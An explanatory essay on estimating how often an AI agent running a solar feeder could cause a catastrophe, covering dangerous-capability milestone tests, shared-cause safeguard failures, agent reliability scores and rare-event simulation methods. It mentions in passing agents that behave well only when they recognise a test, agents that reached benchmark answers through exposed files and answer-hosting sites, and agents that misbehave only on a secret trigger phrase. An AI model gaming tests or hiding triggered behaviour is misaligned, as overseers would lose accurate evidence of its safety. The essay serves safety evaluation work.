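Many accidents require several things to go wrong, and the risk then depends on whether earlier errors remain in place. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out the relevant mathematics for the different problem of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources for itself. Testers divide the task into milestones and start the agent at each one. A "clean sheet" is a record in which the agent never passes a milestone, which is the safe outcome in these tests.

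Suppose the task has k milestones, the agent makes B attempts at single milestones, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. If every failed attempt sends the agent back to the start, it needs k successes in a row. Such a run can begin at roughly B places, so the chance of finishing is about Bpᵏ. If the agent keeps its progress, the k successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts, in about Bᵏ/k! ways, so the chance is about (Bp)ᵏ/k!. Both formulas hold only when p is small and the agent is unlikely to finish.

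With three milestones, 100 attempts and p = 0.001, the chance is about one in 10 million if failures erase progress and one in 6,000 if they do not.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalyse a 2024 test by Phuong and colleagues, in which two of Google's Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. They find, with 97.5 per cent confidence, that if failures erase progress, an agent could make up to 185 attempts while its chance of completing the task stays at or below one in 100. The limit falls to 10 attempts if failures do not erase progress.

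Both figures assume that, whatever has happened before, the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the test. The test does not check this assumption.

The same mathematics can describe an accident on the solar feeder. Suppose an accident takes three errors in order: the agent records a closed switch as open, dismisses an alarm as false, and then raises an export limit too far. Each decision has a one-in-1,000 chance of adding the next error, and the agent makes 100 decisions in two days. The chance of an accident in those two days is about one in 6,000 if the errors stay in the records, but it would be about one in 10 million if every correct decision also repaired the earlier errors.

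If nobody intervened for a year, the chain of errors would almost certainly complete. If staff or a simple program restored the records to a verified state every night, the chance of it completing within a year would be about 0.7 per cent. The agent would be no more accurate, but its errors would have much less time to combine.

### When safeguards fail together

A solar agent that creates a dangerous situation once in ten years meets the target only if its relays, which fail on one demand in 100, are independent of it. Suppose instead that one dangerous situation in 20 begins with a faulty voltage sensor that the relays also use, so that they always fail in that case. The probability that the relays fail when needed becomes:

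0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

The utility should then expect a catastrophe about once in 170 years. Relays that were ten times more reliable would improve this only to about once in 200 years, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared sensor. Giving the relays their own sensor would reduce the risk far more. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) likewise multiplies the effects of controls only where they are separable, and then only as an approximation. It says that analysts must model overlapping controls jointly.

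Testing can easily miss a weakness that programs share. In an example from Butler and Finelli, separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the tester might conclude that the programs were independent.

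Butler and Finelli also describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 programs, all written to do the same job, on a million inputs. The programs failed on an average of seven inputs in 10,000, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Similarly, a language model that checks another may misread the same ambiguous maintenance note, even if different companies trained the two models.

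Testing safeguards separately does not show how often they fail together. Suppose a utility tests two safeguards 300 times each and sees no failures. If it can assume that they fail independently, it can claim with 95 per cent confidence that both fail on fewer than one demand in 40,000. Without that assumption, a bound by Bishop and Povyakalo, cited by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, supports only a claim of fewer than one in 200. To justify the stronger claim, the utility has to test the safeguards together many more times or show from their design that they share no weakness.

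## Tests of whether an AI system behaves predictably

A count of failures measures how often a system went wrong, but not whether anyone could have predicted the failures. Operators need to predict failures to know when to take over. If the solar agent makes most of its mistakes during storms, staff can take over when a storm is forecast, but they could not do this if the same number of mistakes came at random times.

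"Predictable" can refer to at least four properties, and each needs its own test.

| Property | Test on the solar feeder |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Give the agent the same measurements and notes 20 times and compare the export limits it sets |
| Robustness | Reword a maintenance note or change a date format, and see whether the export limit changes |
| Self-knowledge | Record the agent's stated confidence in each decision and compare it with how often the agent is right |
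| Outside forecasting | Have an engineer or a separate program predict which decisions the agent will get wrong, before it makes them |

A system can have one of these properties without the others. A conventional program with a bug is consistent because it gives the same wrong answer every time, but it gives no warning of the error.

### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure these properties. It derives twelve scores for language-model agents from the qualities that aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries require of their equipment, such as the deterministic behaviour that regulators expect of flight software. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The paper's predictability scores cover only how well an agent recognises its own failures,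 and it does not test whether outside observers can forecast the agent's behaviour.

| Group | Score | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that differ between two runs' sequences |
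| | Resources | Falls from 1 towards 0 as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected faults divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio, with changed data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Wording | The same ratio, with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
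| | Discrimination | Chance that a random success had higher stated confidence than a random failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result (1 for success, 0 for failure) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the tasks in which it did |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench (tau-bench) simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds under the airline's rules. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Dropping the flawed tasks made most agents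 look better calibrated, because the faulty answer key had marked confident, correct work as wrong.

Each agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words. Smaller sources of variation remained, such as rounding that depends on how busy the servers are. The researchers warn that this setup may overstate how reliable agents are at the settings that give the best accuracy. They also ran the tasks with altered data formats, with faults such as timeouts injected into tool calls with a probability of 0.2, and with five rewordings of each instruction, written to resemble hurried typing. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers used another language model, GPT-4o, to assess from the transcripts which rules the agent had broken and how badly.

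### Working the scores

An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task gets an outcome consistency score of 1. With four successes, the success rate p is 0.8 and the score drops to (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. With three, the score is (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04. An agent that fails all five runs also scores 1, because the formula measures only whether the runs agree. In an earlier version of the paper, a mistake in the formula gave every task with mixed results a score of zero. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's results site, credits four outside readers with finding the mistake.

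Five runs can reveal an erratic agent but will usually miss a rare failure. An agent that fails a task once in 1,000 attempts will pass all five runs 99.5 per cent of the time. The two benchmarks together give 955 ordinary runs per agent. Even if an agent had passed all of them, and the runs were independent, the 3/n rule would show only that it fails less than about once in 320 attempts.

To illustrate the confidence scores, suppose two agents each make ten decisions and get eight right. Agent A states 80 per cent confidence every time. Agent B states 90 per cent for the eight it gets right and 40 per cent for the two it gets wrong.

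Brier score for A = 1 − (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²)/10 = 0.84

Brier score for B = 1 − (8 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.4²)/10 = 0.96

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, since it states 80 per cent confidence and is right 80 per cent of the time, but staff cannot use its confidence to find the two mistakes. Agent B is less well calibrated but much more useful, because staff who check every decision below 50 per cent will catch both. For a utility that wants to send doubtful decisions to a person, discrimination matters more than calibration.

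### What the tests found

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only slightly. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, the Brier score and robustness. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. On Princeton's site, which averages the two benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 17 to 80 per cent across the 15 agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

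The averaging method explains part of this. Robustness makes up a third of the total, and it has little room to rise because even the least accurate agent scores 0.92. Consistency has plenty of room to rise, but the most accurate agent scores only 0.77, compared with 0.72 for the least accurate.

Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can do a task in more ways, so their runs differ more. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action across runs but in a different order. This may do no harm in a web search, but order matters when a crew isolates a power line, because it must open the breakers before it earths the line.

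Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, accepting only the answers a model was most confident in worked about as well as accepting answers at random for most models. The most accurate agent on Princeton's site has an average discrimination of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. The agents also rated their confidence after they had finished, when a command might already have opened a breaker. A utility would have to ask for ratings before the agent acts and test those separately.

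Most agents coped well with injected faults, but the fault test is fairly mild. In the published code, 20 per cent of calls are faulty, and each faulty call gets up to three retries, with success chances of 30, 50 and 70 per cent. The share of calls that fail for good is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about one in 48. A broken voltage sensor, by contrast, can stay broken for a week. Rewording caused more trouble than faults did, particularly on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different search. Maintenance crews also word their notes differently from one another.

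### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because averages hide rare disasters. Suppose an agent scores 0.85 on each of consistency, predictability and robustness, behaves safely in 99 per cent of tasks and does the greatest possible harm in the rest. Its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. Including safety in the average would raise the agent's overall score from 0.85 to 0.885. Rabanser and colleagues recommend treating any decline in safety as a breach of a hard limit.

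Their separate safety score has a similar weakness, because it multiplies how often an agent breaks rules by how severe the violations are and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that commits a trivial violation (severity 0.25) in 4 per cent of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a violation of the highest severity (1) in 1 per cent of tasks. Because the scale stops at 1, a judge who gave a deleted database the top rating could not rate a regional blackout as more severe.

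The rate and severity of violations are more informative separately than when combined into a safety score. According to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, that model (2024) broke a rule in 64 per cent of τ-bench tasks, with an average severity of 0.7. Princeton's *GPT-5.5* page gives 6 per cent for that model (2026), with an average severity of 0.6. Violations were about ten times rarer but nearly as serious on average. An operator who looked only at the rise in the safety score, from 0.55 to 0.96, would miss this. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents generally, with most failures benign and a few catastrophic.

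### Newer models

Developers have released several generations of models since May 2026, and the newest are much more accurate, but tests from the autumn suggest that agents are still inconsistent on long tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks under identical conditions and found that results varied on 18 per cent of them for OpenAI's GPT-Sol and on 46 per cent for Anthropic's Sonnet. The average score across all tasks hardly changed between runs, because gains on some tasks cancelled losses on others. A utility that tracked only its agent's average score would not notice if the mistakes affected different feeders in every run.

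*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested different agent configurations on four scientific tasks. In 42 per cent of cases, the same configuration finished the task in some runs but not in others. This share ranged from 18 to 72 per cent depending on the task, so a figure from one kind of work is a poor predictor of the figure for another.

When asked the same short, simple question repeatedly, the best models now almost always give the same answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with four versions that differ only in surface details. For the main score, a model attempts each version four times and passes the family only if all 16 answers are correct.

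The top five models got 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts right but passed only 86 per cent of families on average. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92 per cent. This rule magnifies small differences in accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on families.

GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes are concentrated in a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. If each attempt instead had an independent 2.2 per cent chance of failing, the model would pass only 70 per cent of families, fewer than it does. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions a model never gets right and half from questions it gets right only sometimes.

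This difference affects how a utility should count its trials. Running an agent again on the same situation gives new evidence if its errors are random. But if it always fails on particular inputs, repeats add nothing, and only new situations can expose the fault. The solar utility cannot reach 55 million meaningful trials by replaying one year's records 3,000 times.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the failure rates they report are higher than in everyday use. A single person working without tools got 91 per cent of the original questions right. For a control room, the kind of mistake may matter more than the number of mistakes. Misreading pictures caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The most common misreadings were misjudging a position or direction, and miscounting. An agent that reads a network diagram from a screen image could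 misjudge which side of a switch is live, so it is safer to give it the same information as data.

The results also depended on the reasoning effort setting, which affects how much text the model produces before answering. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 74 per cent of families instead of 92. A utility that lowers the effort to get faster decisions needs to repeat its tests.

### Forecasts by an outside observer

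An operator may not need the agent to identify its own limits if someone else can work them out. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5 per cent. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is, and another's on how foggy it is, so a passenger can check the map or the weather before deciding whether to travel. Two others fail in patterns that are hard to describe, if there is any pattern, so a passenger can't predict whether they will fail on a given trip.

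The paper proposes building a separate model that uses the features of a situation to estimate the chance that the AI will handle it well. Unlike the AI's stated confidence, this estimate can come before the AI runs and does not rely on the AI's account of itself. The operator can then refuse to use the AI wherever the estimated chance of harm is above a threshold.

Suppose the solar agent gets 1 per cent of its decisions wrong, and nine in ten of those mistakes happen during storms or unusual switching, when it makes 5 per cent of its decisions. If staff handle those cases themselves, they take on two or three decisions a day, and the agent's error rate on the rest falls to about one in 950. If the mistakes were spread evenly, handing 5 per cent of decisions to staff would leave the agent's error rate on the rest at one in 100.

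*Humanity's First Exam* suggests that such patterns may be hard to find in language models. For the twelve best models, failing one question only weakly predicted failing its near-copies. In most of the families of near-copies that a model failed, it made errors on just one version and answered the other three correctly every time. An agent that handles one storm report well may therefore mishandle another that an engineer would consider identical.

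How hard people found a question was also a poor predictor of how hard it was for models. People did best on pictures, where models did worst, and worst on the logic and arithmetic that models nearly always got right. Models did no better on questions that all four human testers solved than on those that one tester missed. An engineer who assumes that the agent will find easy what people find easy could leave it unsupervised on decisions it is likely to get wrong.

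Other models' mistakes were more informative. In one family of four versions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three caused almost no failures. A utility could therefore run several companies' models on its test cases and study the cases where any of them fails. The result is also a reason not to use one language model as a backup for another, since both may fail on the same case.

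A predictor also needs examples of failure to learn from. It can learn to predict an agent's ordinary mistakes, but a catastrophe expected once in 1,000 years provides no examples. At best, it can forecast the smaller errors that come before one. Forecasting how often a model will misbehave across all its users is a separate problem, and the accuracy of that forecast depends on how closely the test conditions match real use.

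### Predictable systems that are unsafe

Claude 3 Haiku completed about one in five of its τ-bench tasks correctly. It still scored 0.76 for outcome consistency and 0.98 for robustness, because it usually failed the same tasks every time and rewording them did not make it worse. Both scores measure whether performance changes, so an agent that performs poorly can still score well.

Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent may be consistent, robust and calibrated while pursuing aims its user does not share. An agent that behaved well only because it recognised the test would probably behave well in all five runs.

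Consistency can increase the damage when a utility runs many copies of an agent. Suppose 1,000 feeders face the same heatwave and the agent has a one-in-100 chance of setting a dangerous limit. If each copy errs independently, about ten feeders are in danger. If the agent always gives the same answer to the same conditions, there is a 99 per cent chance that no feeders are in danger and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 are. The expected number is ten in both cases, but the consistent agent's failures all happen at once. However, a single test under those conditions would reveal the consistent agent's fault.

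Developers can also raise the scores without making an agent safer. An agent that states its average success rate every time will look well calibrated, like Agent A. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimising for the scores could create a false sense of security. Tests can also easily leak their answers. When the researchers audited their GAIA setup, they found that the file containing each task's answer was in a folder the agent could open, and that file paths revealed the benchmark's name. In many cases, agents had gone straight to websites that host the answers. The researchers closed these routes before producing the final results.

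An unpredictable system can still be safe. If every export limit within a fixed range is safe, it hardly matters that the agent sets 310 kilowatts on one run and 340 on the next. The danger depends on whether the agent ever tries to set a limit outside the range, and whether something stops it.

### From office tasks to a control room

None of these experiments involved physical equipment. A wrong refund is easy to reverse, and each test run starts from a clean database, whereas a bad export limit changes the voltage that the agent reads next. Consistency scores differ even between two kinds of office work. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, and there is little reason to expect either figure to hold on a power network.

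Military command posts resemble control rooms in that their staff also act on incomplete reports under time pressure. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that language models' outputs can vary substantially between runs, even at settings that users expect to be deterministic. Each step of an agent's work affects the next, so a small early difference can change the outcome, and trials are harder to treat as independent.

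In one respect, though, an AI agent in a control room is easier to test than one in an office. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues did not use this definition because, for a general assistant, nobody can specify exactly what counts as a failure, what requests will arrive or what conditions will apply. The solar utility can specify these fairly well because it has a list of catastrophic states and years of records of load, weather and switching, and it can restrict the agent to conditions it has tested.

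Rabanser and colleagues make four recommendations. Testers should run tasks repeatedly under changing conditions, and test again as the agent's surroundings change. Developers should design agents for reliability as well as accuracy. Organisations should set minimum scores that an agent must reach before it moves from trial to deployment. The requirements should rise with the agent's autonomy, because an agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful adviser but is unacceptable when it acts alone.

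*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adds two sensible rules for such a gate. Testers should set the minimum scores before the runs begin, and they should never merge the scores into one number. A utility could draw several hundred situations from its records, run each at least 20 times, and repeat the runs with reworded notes and with sensors that stay broken. It would count every attempt to set an unsafe export limit, and a good average on other measures would not make up for even one such attempt.

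## Estimating the rate of rare catastrophes by simulation

A few hundred situations from a utility's records will almost never include one in which the AI would cause a catastrophe. A simulator can produce situations that have never happened, and the tester can make most of them dangerous. The tester lists the catastrophic outcomes, models the plant and whatever disturbs it, lets the AI operate the model, counts the catastrophes, and calculates the catastrophe rate and its uncertainty.

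### Listing the outcomes

A simulation counts only the outcomes its designers defined, so engineers start with a hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system can cause harm. One established method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control, not only of parts. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes its four steps. First, analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that lead to them. Second, they draw the control structure, showing who or what commands each part and what feedback comes back. Third, they ask how each command could be unsafe, and fourth, they trace the possible causes.

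A command can be unsafe in four ways. For the solar agent's export limits, these might be:

| Type of unsafe command | Example on the solar feeder |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | Demand falls and the agent leaves the limits high |
| Given when not needed | The agent raises a limit while a repair crew has part of the line disconnected |
| Given at the wrong time | The agent lowers the limits after the voltage has already damaged equipment |
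| Kept for the wrong length of time | A temporary high limit stays in force after the reason for it has gone |

STPA can reveal accidents in which every component works as designed. For example, the agent might correctly raise a limit just as a neighbouring controller correctly moves a large customer to another line, and the two changes together push the voltage too high. But Barrett and colleagues know of no method, including STPA, that is guaranteed to find every hazard.

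The tester then turns each outcome into a condition that a program can check. *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems* (2026) assumes that a separated part of the grid blacks out completely if its frequency changes faster than 1 hertz per second. With a physical definition like this, the program counts a blackout whatever its cause, including causes the analysts missed, as long as the simulator can reproduce them.

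### Running the AI in the model

The simulator needs a model of the plant and a model of the disturbances, such as clouds, changes in demand, equipment faults and bad sensor readings. Each disturbance needs a probability, because the final rate is an average over all of them. A utility can estimate the probabilities of different levels of sunshine and demand from its records. Estimating the probability of a particular maintenance note is much harder. The utility could have a second language model write notes in the style of real ones, but the resulting rate would apply to an agent that reads that model's notes rather than real ones.

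The simulation should use the exact version of the agent that the utility plans to deploy, with the same instructions and tools, and the agent's commands should change the simulated voltage. The simulation should also include the relays and any sensors they share with the agent, so that the count includes common-cause failures.

On the feeder, one run could simulate one day of 50 decisions. The target of one catastrophe in 1,000 years would then be one in 365,000 runs.

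### Why plain random sampling fails

The simplest approach is to draw each day at random from the disturbance model and record the share of days that end in catastrophe. If the true probability is p and the tester makes n independent runs, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is

relative standard error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

If a tester runs n independent simulations, each with a small probability p of failure, the expected number of failures is np, and the standard error of the estimated probability is about p/√(np). A standard error of 10 per cent of p therefore requires about 100 failures, however rare they are. If p is one in a million, the tester needs about 100 million runs. With only a million runs, there is a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failures.

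If the solar agent just meets its target, observing 100 catastrophes takes 100,000 simulated years. At ten seconds per decision, the simulation would run for about 580 years on one computer, or seven months on 1,000. The 3/n rule requires far fewer runs to show that the rate is below a limit, but if none of those runs ends in catastrophe, the utility does not learn what a failure would look like or how close the agent comes to one.

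### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous cases more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the real probability of a situation x, and q(x) is the probability with which the tester samples it, each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure instead of one:

estimated failure probability = (1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs that failed

If the tester samples a situation 1,000 times more often than it would occur in operation, each sample of it counts for a thousandth as much. The estimate is correct on average for any sampling distribution q that gives some probability to every possible failure, but a badly chosen q can make the estimate vary widely from one set of simulations to the next.

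Suppose a single number, x, describes how severe the day's disturbance is. It follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and the agent fails whenever x is above 4.75. The probability of that is almost exactly one in a million. The tester instead draws x from a bell curve of the same width centred on 4.75, so about half the runs fail. The weight of each failure is

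p(x)/q(x) = exp(4.75²/2 − 4.75x)

A failure at x = 4.75 counts as about 1/79,000 of a failure, and one at 5.25 as about 1/850,000. With this correction, the variance of the estimate from a single run is about 5.4 times the square of the true probability, whereas with plain sampling it is about a million times. A standard error of 10 per cent therefore takes 5.4/0.1², or about 540 runs, instead of 100 million.

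This worked because the tester knew where the failures were, but on a real grid someone has to find them first. *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* (2026) uses optimisation to find the most probable combination of loads that makes the voltage collapse. It then estimates the probability of collapse from the number of standard deviations between that combination and normal conditions. A distance of 4.75 standard deviations gives a probability of one in a million, as in the example. A second formula corrects for the curvature of the boundary between stable and unstable conditions. On test systems, the estimates converged to those of plain sampling as collapse became rarer.

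*Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) applied the same shift to soil slopes, centring the sampling on the failure point. It needed only 300 runs to estimate a collapse probability of 9.1 in 10,000, with an interval from 6.5 to 12. Fitting a standard curve to ordinary runs and extending it into the tail gave an answer 2.7 times too high. Extrapolating from ordinary days on the feeder may give an equally poor estimate of the catastrophe rate.

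When nobody knows the failure point, the tester can use the cross-entropy method, which fits the sampling distribution to the most dangerous cases found so far. *Counterfactual Screening of Rare Secondary Overloads in Power Grids* (2026) used this method on a model of the western North American grid to choose which line fails and for how long. It then froze the distribution and estimated the rate from new runs. Without the new runs, a few chance failures early in the search could influence both the sampling distribution and the estimate.

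*Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) trains a fast program to predict failures and uses a smaller number of full simulations to correct the program's errors, without changing the sampling distribution. The estimate is right on average however poor the predictions are. But failures that the program misses are still rare, and the tester has to find them by plain sampling. If the program predicts 90 per cent of one-in-a-million failures and raises no false alarms, the tester still needs about 10 million full runs for a 10 per cent standard error.

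### Subset simulation

Subset simulation, a form of multilevel splitting, reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. The tester chooses rising danger levels, such as voltages L₁, L₂ and so on up to the catastrophic one, and multiplies:

P(catastrophe) = P(reach L₁) × P(reach L₂ after L₁) × … × P(catastrophe after the last level)

If a run has a one in ten chance of reaching each level from the one before, its chance of reaching the sixth is one in a million. The tester starts with ordinary runs, keeps those that reach the first level, and starts new runs from them until enough reach the second. The tester then repeats this for each remaining level. With 5,400 runs at each level, or about 32,000 in total, the standard error would be about 10 per cent of the estimate if the runs were independent. But runs that share an ancestor resemble one another, so the tester needs more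 runs to get the same accuracy.

Liu, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events*, found this method more efficient than plain sampling on a nine-node test grid. They also used the rare failures they found to design changes that eliminated those failures. The method in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) saves the simulator's complete state each time a run reaches a new level, so later runs can restart from there. The saved state would have to include the solar agent's memory and notes. If the agent were fully deterministic, it would also need slightly different disturbances after each restart, or every run from the same saved state would repeat the same day.

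Splitting works best when danger builds up gradually. An overload that spreads from line to line passes through clear levels, but an agent that misreads a switching diagram may take the grid from normal voltage to catastrophe in one command. The tester could not then use rising voltage to decide which runs to keep, and would need another measure of danger, such as how far the agent's record of the switches differs from their actual positions.

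### Adaptive stress testing of aircraft systems

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable way a system can fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used it in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) to test prototypes of ACAS X, which the FAA was developing to replace an older system, TCAS. ACAS X tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

A search program chose the simulator's random numbers, which determined how the pilots flew when the system was not instructing them. The program was rewarded for causing a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If it failed, it lost more points the farther apart the aircraft had stayed. It also lost points for improbable manoeuvres, so it learned to produce plausible accidents.

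The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. Plain sampling with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft case. The 18 per cent is not an accident rate, because the program was designed to cause accidents, and many of those it found would be extremely rare in real flight. A failed search also does not prove that an encounter is safe.

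The failures were useful to the developers. In one, three aircraft sent each other conflicting messages, all received the same instruction, and gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. Lee and colleagues also ran the new system, ACAS X, alongside the old one, TCAS, in 2,700 encounters. ACAS X allowed a near-collision that TCAS avoided in 10 of them, and the reverse happened in 22. A utility that replaces a conventional program with an AI agent could run the same comparison, because an agent that is safer overall may still fail where the old program was reliable.

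The accident rates came from separate simulations of large sets of encounters. In a set of 75 million, aircraft using ACAS X had a near-collision in about 3.6 of every 10,000 encounters, 17 per cent fewer than with TCAS. In another set of 100,000, they had one in about 190 of every 10,000, 54 per cent fewer than with TCAS. The ACAS X rate was about 50 times higher in the second set, so a rate means little unless the tester also reports which situations were simulated.

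RTCA, a US aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X in September 2018, and Lee and colleagues say their results contributed to the certification case. The developers also tested the system outside simulation. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes two major flight tests during development and a nine-month US-wide evaluation of ACAS Xa, the version meant as a direct replacement for TCAS. In Lee and colleagues' simulator, every pilot obeyed every instruction after a fixed delay of three or five seconds, which real pilots may not do.

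### Learned agents and driverless cars

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tested AI agents that had learned by trial and error to keep a simulated humanoid standing or to drive a simulated racing car. After training on 300,000 attempts, a typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000. Even a test as long as the training would have had more than a 5 per cent chance of recording no falls.

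Agents fail often early in training, so Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on those failures to predict which starting positions are dangerous. They then tested the finished agent mainly from those positions and used importance sampling to correct the estimated failure rate for this choice of positions.

| Task | Humanoid: plain sampling | Humanoid: guided | Driving: plain sampling | Driving: guided |
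|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | 110,000 runs | 33 runs | 1,000 runs | 5 runs |
| Estimate the rate within a factor of three, with 95 per cent reliability | 510,000 runs | 15,000 runs | 11,000 runs | 750 runs |

The figures for finding one failure are medians over five agents. Compared with plain sampling, guided search found a humanoid failure about 3,100 times faster, but guided estimation reduced the number of runs only 34-fold. Estimation gains less because the tester has to sample every kind of failure that contributes much to the rate, while finding a failure takes only one dangerous position.

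The method relies on the finished agent failing in ways that resemble the weaker agents' failures. Uesato and colleagues warn that if the predictor underestimates the risk of failure in some positions, a limited test will often give too low a failure rate. They also tried replaying the situations in which agents had failed during training. This revealed no failures in one humanoid agent, because it had learned to handle those situations but could still fail in others. A utility that tests an updated solar agent only on its predecessor's accidents could likewise miss the failures that remain.

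Feng, Sun and colleagues took a similar approach to traffic in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained the surrounding simulated cars to make dangerous manoeuvres at well-chosen moments, then weighted the results to estimate the crash rate in ordinary traffic. Dangerous moments are so rare that these cars learn nothing from most driving data. The researchers therefore removed the uneventful parts, which Michigan Engineering (2023) describes as training only on safety-critical data.

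A real automated car then drove on highway and urban test tracks while a computer added simulated traffic around it. The method reduced testing by a factor of between 1,000 and 100,000. Those factors would reduce Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. The correction is valid only if the original traffic model assigns the right probabilities to dangerous manoeuvres, and there is little data on those manoeuvres.

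### Rare outputs of language models

A language-model agent is harder to test this way because its inputs are text. There is no obvious way to make a maintenance note slightly more dangerous, as a tester might make a cloud slightly darker. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a very simple version of the problem. They fed random text to three small models and tried to estimate how often each would choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word).

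The chosen outputs had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured the true values with about 4.3 billion samples per test, then allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model. Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for text that triggered the output. Two others, without searching for such text, fitted a distribution to the model's internal numbers or output scores during ordinary runs and used it to estimate the probability of the rare output. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and both approaches were more accurate than plain sampling.

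Importance sampling can fail when examples of the rare event are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the case of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambling function designed to be practically impossible to reverse. This makes it infeasible to find an input that produces a given output, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the scrambling as random. An agent that misbehaves only when it sees a secret phrase would be similarly hard to catch by search.

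*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeats the tests and reports that the importance samplers often returned exactly zero for the rarest outputs. An operator deciding whether to deploy a system could mistake an estimate of zero for perfect safety. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a utility would not know. Parulekar and Liu applied multilevel splitting to the model's internal numbers, which they could change gradually. Their estimates were less biased than those of the best earlier method that used internal numbers, but varied more. The earlier method tended to overestimate, which may be preferable when an underestimate could lead to a catastrophe.

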